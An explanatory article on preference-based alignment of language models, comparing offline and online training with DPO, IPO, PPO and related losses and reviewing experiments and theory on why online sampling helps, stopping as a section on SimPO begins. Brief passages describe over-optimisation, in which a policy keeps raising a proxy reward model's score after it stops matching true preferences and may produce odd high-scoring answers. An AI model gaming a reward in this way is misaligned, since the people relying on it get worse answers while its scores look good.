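# Offline and online sampling in preference-based alignment, and the difficulty of combining GRPO and GSPO with pairwise losses

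## How language models are trained on preferences

After a large language model has learned to predict text, preference-based alignment uses judgements about which answers are better to make good answers more probable. Developers do this mainly in two ways. In the first, they collect pairs of answers in advance, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to reduce a loss, a quantity that falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known loss of this kind. In the second, the model writes a group of new answers to each prompt during training, an automatic check or a second model gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers with above-average rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) work this way.

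Pairwise losses are hard to combine with methods that sample and score groups of answers. A pairwise loss takes exactly two answers and depends on the difference between their scores. A group method takes any number of answers and multiplies each one's training signal by its group-relative advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with a version of DPO extended to groups, called them "very different loss functions", and asked whether the two could be combined. The difficulty may lie partly in the losses themselves and partly in custom, since practitioners have mostly used pairwise losses on answers collected before training and group methods on answers sampled during it.

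### Policies, answers and preference pairs

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model amounts to a probability distribution over all possible answers to the prompt. Reinforcement learning has a name for such a distribution, a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training code works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

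$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the sum can easily fall below −100.

The simplest way to improve a policy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and training raises the log-probability of each. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, starts with this step, on about 13,000 prompts. Writing demonstrations takes a lot of work, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a better one. Training can therefore use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four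 to nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

Labellers disagree. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a preference label is better treated as the outcome of a chance process than as a fact about the two answers. The usual description of that process is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference:

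$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward difference of 0 gives each answer an even chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model also assumes that one number per answer can explain every comparison, so no set of scores fits if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

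### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced to output a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. They fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which makes the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

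The policy is then trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those.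 A policy that maximises these scores can end up producing odd answers that score well, or giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

In most reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions, each of which changes its situation. Training on preferences is simpler. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the single action, and the reward comes once, at the end (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

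The expectation in the objective runs over answers that the policy itself samples, and sampling discrete tokens is not an operation that one can differentiate. Policy-gradient methods get round this. They draw answers from the policy, then multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by an advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, the policy-gradient method on which InstructGPT relied. PPO alternates between sampling a batch and making several updates on that batch. After the first update the policy no longer matches the copy that produced the samples (the sampling policy), so PPO multiplies the advantage $A_t$ by an importance ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability now divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The quantity it maximises is

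$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result was 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. These experiments used small networks, but a few overly large updates can ruin a language model's policy in the same way.

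This approach works, but it is computationally demanding. A typical setup uses four networks (policy, reference model, reward model, and a value function that estimates the expected reward), and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can aim at the same objective with the preference pairs alone. Write $h_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer: its log-probability under a policy $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's answers, so both terms of the objective fit under one expectation:

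$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(y) \,\big]$$

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and substituting $\pi^*$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the objective.

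This formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every answer the model could write. The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula backwards and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking which parameters make the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss:

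$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the trainable policy, and the average is over the preference pairs in the dataset. The loss has the same form as the one for a reward model, but the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(y)$ replaces the reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

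The gradient shows what one update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Training follows the negative of this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes scaled by the sigmoid in front. This weight is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is the better one. It is above one half while the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin in favour of the chosen answer grows and less error remains to correct. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

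The weight in DPO's gradient never quite reaches zero. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat DPO as one of a family of losses that apply different functions to the same difference of log-ratios. They point out that DPO's logistic function keeps enlarging the margin without limit if the chosen and rejected answers are cleanly separable. SLiC, an older loss in the family, uses a hinge, so its gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches a fixed size. IPO, also in the family, uses a squared error that pulls the margin back when it overshoots a target. Some losses developed after DPO, including SimPO and Afanasyev and Iov's SLIME (2026), build in a margin of a chosen size.

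### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected answer −52. After some training, the policy gives them −41 and −58, so the log-ratios are +4 and −6. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, the margin is 1, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$. The weight on the update is $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$, or about 0.027 after multiplying by $\beta$. The table compares this state of the pair with three other possible states.

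| State of the pair | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Ranked wrongly | −6 | +4 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Ranked correctly | +4 | −6 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Far apart | +12 | −18 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Every pair starts in the first row because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero. This includes pairs like this one, where the reference model already assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

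A margin of 1 here reflects a large change in the policy. The chosen answer has become about 55 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 400 times less probable, yet the implied preference for the chosen answer is only 73% because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 1$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 10 and a weight of less than 0.0001.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one again give a margin of 1 and the same loss, although the chosen answer is about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model. According to Lambert, both probabilities commonly fall in practice, and the rejected one falls further.

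### Which model wrote the answers, and when

DPO did well in its first tests. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, several later comparisons have put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, though developers still use DPO widely because it is simple to run. One explanation Lambert reports for this gap is the data rather than the formula, since the answers in a DPO dataset usually come from an earlier model or a different one.

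Training is offline if the answers existed before it began, and online if the current policy writes them at each step. Lanchantin and colleagues measure the range between the two with $s$, the number of updates to the policy between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Online training has $s = 1$ and offline training has $s = \infty$. Anything between is semi-online. With $s = 10$, for example, the policy learns from answers written by a copy of itself that is up to nine updates old.

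Whether training is offline or online depends on how the answers used in the policy update are generated, regardless of when the preference labels were collected. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model, which is also the policy's starting point, generates the answer pairs. This is still offline, since the answers do not change as the policy does. Iterative DPO, which trains on a whole dataset and then generates a new one with the resulting model, is semi-online with a large $s$. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage is online because its updates use answers sampled from the current policy, even though most of the human comparisons behind its reward model concerned answers by earlier, supervised models.

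Mathematically, the source of the answers should matter, because the KL penalty in the original objective averages over the policy's own answers, while DPO evaluates its log-ratios only on answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting regularisation generally differs from the intended KL penalty. The optimal policy is the same in theory, but during training an offline loss does not directly constrain answers missing from the dataset, and the policy may drift towards them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which iterative DPO consistently outperforms offline DPO. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) goes further and suggests that the distinction between online and offline matters more in practice than the one between reinforcement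 learning and supervised learning.

The literature often runs these two lines together, with "DPO" standing for offline training and "RL" for online. They are separate choices. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey, accordingly treats the source of the answers and the way preferences enter the loss as different stages of one pipeline. All four combinations exist:

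| | Pairwise loss: depends on the gap between two answers | Reward-weighted loss: weights each answer by its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | DPO as first published, IPO, SLiC | Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression |
| **Online** | Online DPO | PPO, GRPO, GSPO |

The offline, reward-weighted approach is the least familiar, but it follows from the formula for $\pi^*$ above. Under that formula, the best policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so one can take stored answers from the reference model, weight them the same way, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning. KTO is a related offline loss that, as Afanasyev and Iov summarise it, doesn't need pairs, only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer.

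DPO uses the same formula offline and online. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes online DPO as the same method with the fixed dataset replaced by one built up from the current policy's answers, and *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) likewise presents DPO as a loss that can be used with either kind of data. At each step of online training, the policy generates several answers, a reward model or correctness check selects a better and a worse one, and the loss is computed on them as on any other pair.

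Using old answers with PPO or GRPO is harder than using fresh answers with a pairwise loss. PPO and GRPO estimate an average over the policy's own answers, so they need answers from a recent copy of the policy. The importance ratio can correct for only a little staleness before clipping removes the training signal. Because a pairwise loss can use fresh answers as readily as old ones, fresh sampling alone cannot be what distinguishes DPO from GRPO. A deeper difference is how they weight each update. DPO's weight depends on the policy's own log-probabilities and shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, whereas GRPO's group-relative advantage depends only on the rewards and stays the same however probable the answer has become.

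## The Google DeepMind experiment: one loss on fixed pairs and on fresh pairs

A pairwise loss can use old or fresh answers, so researchers can change where the answers come from and keep the loss the same. Tang, Guo and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (May 2024), soon after several of them had written *Generalized Preference Optimization*. Their largest model had 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They did not include GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues later included in their own comparison.

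There was reason to doubt that fresh answers would help, because their labels come from a model trained on the same fixed pairs. Online training therefore adds no new human judgements. In reinforcement learning for games, by contrast, an online agent collects true scores that an offline agent never sees.

### The IPO loss and the two arms

Both arms of the experiment used IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), the squared-error member of DPO's family of losses. With $h_\theta$ again standing for an answer's log-ratio, the loss is

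$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main runs, the target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 5. The pair worked through earlier, with log-ratios of +4 and −6, has a difference of 10, so IPO would pull the two answers back together where DPO would go on pushing them apart. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller target and a policy that stays closer to the reference model. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix and its description of $\beta$ both imply $1/(2\beta)$.)

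Tang and colleagues used IPO, so the offline and online arms could share the loss, the prompts and the starting policy. They avoided PPO because it has no obvious offline version. The offline arm drew its pairs from a fixed dataset. The online arm sampled two new answers from the current policy at each step, and a preference model marked the better one.

The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels and used it in place of human raters, so that they could get a ground-truth label for any pair. They relabelled every pair in the original dataset with this model and, in the offline arm, trained the policy directly on the results. For the online arm, they first trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same relabelled pairs, then used it to label the fresh answers. In the main runs, the proxy and the policies had 770 million parameters each.

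The two arms therefore differ in the source of their labels as well as their answers. The offline labels come from the ground truth, while the online labels come from an imperfect imitation of it, which should put the online arm at a disadvantage.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. They had trained the opponent online with the golden model's labels.

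The researchers plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised policy and compared the arms' win rates at equal divergence. Comparing win rates alone would be unfair, since one policy may have trained for longer or under a weaker penalty than another. Matching on KL divergence does not account for computation, which is greater for online training because it has to generate answers and run a preference model.

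### Higher peaks at the same distance

In both arms, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on its training objective after that objective no longer matches the ground truth. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Part of the cause was visible in the online arm, where the proxy's labels became less accurate during training as the policy began to write answers unlike those the proxy had learned from.

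Online training generally gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, but used a single fixed setting for online training. They took all their prompts from the training data, so the curves don't measure performance on new prompts.

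### Five explanations for the gap

The online arm might have done better because it trained on a wider variety of answers, written by many successive versions of the policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, together with the proxy's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since the starting point and the data are identical, and the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of training. They then shuffled the saved pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The prompts, answers and labels were the same, but answers written by a much later policy could now appear early in training. Overall, this did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the results were close to those of the online arm.

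Slightly shuffling the order of the pairs left the results close to the online ones, and only extensive shuffling lowered them. A policy can evidently learn from slightly stale pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues later measured this tolerance.

Low-quality answers in the fixed dataset do not seem to explain why offline training did worse. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, to generate both answers to every prompt. The golden model labeled the pairs, and a new policy was trained on them offline for 20,000 steps. It was only slightly better than the supervised starting point. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory behind IPO, which assumes that the policy that generated the data gives every possible answer some probability. Under that assumption, the best solution is a policy that beats the data-generating policy as often as the KL penalty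 allows. In the experiment, the data-generating policy remained far better than any policy trained on its answers. The researchers suspect that the assumption fails because a strong policy concentrates on a narrow range of answers.

The results did not support the third explanation, that online training works better because it makes policies better at telling good answers from bad. A policy can be used as a classifier by treating the answer with the higher log-ratio as the preferred one. The explanation was plausible because the proxy reached 70 to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, against 60 to 70% for the offline policies. But the online policies wrote better answers despite scoring below 50% on the same pairs, no better than guessing. Among offline checkpoints, too, accuracy had little to do with win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' low accuracy to their changing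 training data. Once a policy has learned to separate one batch of pairs, it starts to write different answers and has to learn from those instead.

The researchers also tracked the probability of the chosen answers in the original dataset. It fell in every kind of run, and furthest offline. Lambert describes the same fall as common in practice. A pairwise loss therefore doesn't act like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with some extra pressure against the rejected ones. Later losses such as SLIME are designed partly to prevent this fall.

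The fourth test replaced IPO with Best-of-2, a loss that doesn't compare answers. The preference model picks the better of two answers, and training raises that answer's probability, as in supervised fine-tuning. Online training still did better than offline, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline did about as well. With Best-of-2, the shuffled pairs gave nearly the same curve as online training, whereas with IPO they had mostly fallen well short. Stale answers seem to do more harm when the loss compares them than when it only raises the probability of the better one. A method that applies a margin loss to sampled answers may therefore need fresher samples than one that only reinforces good answers, although one experiment with one pair of losses is weak evidence for that.

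Finally, Tang and colleagues tested whether larger policies avoid the problem by repeating the runs with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, shuffling hurt the larger policies much less. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also shrank, but much more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would close. They had to shorten training and use smaller batches for the larger models, so the comparison across sizes is less controlled than the others.

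### Fixed pairs from near the starting point

Variety and quality did not explain the gap, so Tang and colleagues looked for a property of a fixed dataset that would help. They built datasets of answer pairs, with the two answers in each pair taken from different stages of an online run, and had the golden model label each pair.

| Who wrote the two answers | Answers close to the starting policy | Offline result |
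|---|---|---|
| The original dataset, similar to two answers from the starting policy | Both | Among the best |
| The starting policy and the online policy after 800 steps | One | Among the best |
| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 | Neither | Worse |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Neither | Barely better than the starting policy |

The original dataset belongs in the first row because supervised fine-tuning had used both answers of every pair, so the starting policy wrote in a similar way. It helped if the starting policy might have written at least one answer in a pair. A large difference in quality between the two answers did not help by itself, as the third row shows. At the beginning of offline training, a pair with an answer like the policy's own is almost a fresh sample, so the first updates resemble those of an online run, but the pair becomes stale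 as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Tang and colleagues do not conclude that offline losses must do worse, since developers can keep refreshing the dataset. They show that recent answers help but do not explain why. Three theoretical papers have since proposed explanations for the gap.

### Coverage: answers that the data barely reach

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, published at NeurIPS 2024, attribute the gap to coverage. In their analysis the reference model writes the data, and it covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

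$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

If $C = 50$, no answer is more than 50 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Global coverage requires a single $C$ that holds for every policy training could produce, which is a strong requirement. Suppose the reference model gives some answer a log-probability of −100, which is ordinary for an answer of a few hundred tokens. To cover a policy that always gives that answer, $C$ would have to be at least $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Local coverage requires $C$ to hold only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model, so $C$ can be far smaller.

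Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. The gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for reinforcement learning. An error that is small on the data can grow by a factor of $C$ once the policy generates other answers.

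A prompt with three possible answers shows how DPO fails. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero, so the dataset contains only the first two. If those two are equally good, the best policy is the reference model itself. If training lowers both of their log-ratios by 0.1, each answer's probability drops to about 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third answer. The DPO loss does not change, because the two log-ratios have fallen equally. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of each of the first two answers is off by only 0.01. But the KL divergence from the reference model is now infinite, because the policy gives positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

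Online reinforcement learning estimates the KL penalty on answers sampled from the policy, so it would soon sample the third answer and penalize it. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. They acknowledge that this is not a complete safeguard, because a policy can stay within such a limit and still make some answers vastly more probable than they were.

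If missing regularisation is the problem, adding it should help. In HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), Song and colleagues combined DPO on fixed pairs with a KL penalty on fresh answers, which need no labels. They compared HyPO with DPO at summarising Reddit posts, using open Pythia models and GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
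| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It successfully combines a pairwise loss with online samples, although it uses the samples only to keep the policy near the reference. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory may not explain everything online training does.

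In the DeepMind shuffling test, Tang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the range of prompts and answers in a dataset, which shuffling keeps fixed while changing the order. Song and colleagues use it to mean a ratio of probabilities over every answer the model could write. The main online runs produced about 128,000 pairs (4,000 steps with 32 pairs each), a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so global coverage fails for the shuffled pairs just as it does for the original ones. The shuffling test therefore does not refute the theorem, and the theorem does not explain the shuffling test, because it describes the policy at the end of training and does not account for the order of the data.

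The theorem fits the failure of the strong policy's answers better. Those answers come from a narrow range that the starting policy seldom writes, so they do little to control how a policy near the starting point will behave. Song and colleagues also give a less worrying explanation for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. They construct a case in which the best answer is missing from the data but resembles the answers in it. DPO then lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset and correctly raises that of the missing one. If the model can't generalise in this way, the probability can move to a bad answer instead, so the fall alone is not enough to judge whether training is going well.

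### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the same doubt about online training, which adds no new human judgements. They prove that online and offline training lead to the same policies if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect. When a reference model is involved, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the best solution.

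In practice the two routes led to different results, even when both used the DPO loss. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a controlled test on the same kind of Reddit summaries. For the online arm, a policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
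|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online policies took no more gradient steps than the offline policies they are compared with. The answers came from the policy at the start of each run, so the procedure is closer to one round of iterative DPO than to sampling at every step. This round helped, which agrees with the DeepMind result on answers close to the starting policy.

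Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to write one. For example, judging whether a summary is accurate and short takes less skill than writing one that is. A reward model has to learn only the easier task, so it needs fewer preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that simple reward model, which rules out most of the policies that offline DPO would have to consider. On this account, online training does better because it makes better use of limited data.

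The experiments give some support to the claim that checking is easier than writing. A reward model of 1.4 billion parameters chose the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. The account also predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish when writing is no harder than checking, and Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and a round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a human summary that the model could not see. A reward model would have to know that summary to judge an answer perfectly, and it could then write the summary out itself. Online DPO did not improve the overlap score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352.

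This account also helps explain why the proxy in the DeepMind experiment was a better classifier than a policy of the same size. The proxy received both answers together, which might have been enough to give it the advantage. But the reward models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* score one answer at a time, and they still predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies of the same size.

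Swamy and colleagues dispute both earlier explanations. The coverage account falls short, they say, because HyPO closes only part of the gap and because online DPO still did better in their own test, where both arms used the same form of regularisation. They also object that nobody, including Tang and colleagues, has explained how fresh answers can help when the labels come from a model trained on the old pairs.

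The shuffling test weakens this last objection. The shuffled pairs carried the proxy's labels for all the answers in the online run, so the dataset contained all the signal the proxy had provided online. Offline training on it still mostly did worse than online training. An easily learned reward model may well explain where the useful signal comes from, but the policy also seems to need that signal on answers it is currently likely to write.

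### When the models are too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (ICML 2026), Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the models can represent the right solution. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward or the best policy, for instance because it is too small. They compare DPO with the older method of training a reward model first, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which method does better depends on which model is misspecified, the reward model or the policy.

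| What the models can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| The true reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and fresh pairs may not help DPO |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither, and both models have the same limits | RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one model is more limited than the other | Either can win |

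Their proofs use small examples with three answers. In one, answers A and B both have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy's score for C is always the average of its scores for A and B, so it can make C rare only by strongly favouring A over B or B over A. With $\beta = 1$ and a cap on how far the scores can spread, the best policy available gives A 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%. Its value, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, is about 9.9, compared with 8 for the starting policy.

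RLHF finds this policy because it has access to the rewards and maximises the value directly. DPO stays at one third each because A and B are equally good in the data, so separating their scores raises the loss on that pair, and the preference for A over C pushes the scores in the opposite direction from the preference for B over C. Fresh pairs do not help here. Shi and colleagues tried online DPO with PILAF, a way of sampling pairs meant to bring DPO's loss close to the original objective, and it ended at the same point.

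Changing one reward reverses the conclusion about fresh pairs. If A is worth 24, B 12 and C 0, and the reward model has the same limitation as the policy, solving the example's equations shows that offline DPO and RLHF now both settle at about 59% for A and 28% for C. Online DPO, with both answers drawn from the current policy, reaches 86.7% and 11.7%. The difference comes from the comparison between B and C, which pulls the policy away from A. This comparison is as common as any other in the fixed data, but it nearly disappears in online training because the policy writes B less often as it comes to favour A. A limited model can't fit every pair at once, and fresh sampling concentrates its training on the pairs that matter for the answers it gives.

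Shi and colleagues tested the theory's main predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using a dataset about safe answers. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, while DPO did better when they weakened the reward model and left the policy intact. Both results matched the theory, though runs of this size are weak evidence about present-day models.

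Limited data can have a similar effect even when both models could represent the truth. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the two numerators are about 69 and 1,000. DPO does worse because a policy has to learn how each token affects the reward expected from possible continuations, which depends on the reference model as well as the simple reward. The result supports the idea that checking answers is easier to learn than writing them, though the reward model's better rate requires a search over which features matter, and a faster method has a weaker guarantee.

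The DeepMind experiment is probably a case where neither the policy nor the proxy can represent the true preferences, since each had 770 million parameters and the preferences came from a model 14 times that size. The example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 shows how fresh pairs can help in such a case without any change to the loss. The experiment doesn't exactly match the proofs, though, because online DPO in the proofs learns from the true preferences between fresh answers, while DeepMind's policies learned from a proxy whose labels became less accurate as training went on.

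## SimPO and SLIME: margin losses on fixed pairs

In the DeepMind experiment, the chosen answers became less probable even though the IPO loss set a target for the gap between the two answers. SimPO and SLIME also aim for a set margin, but without a reference model. Of the two, only SLIME has extra terms to keep the chosen answer probable. Both were tested on pairs that stayed the same throughout training.

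### SimPO's loss

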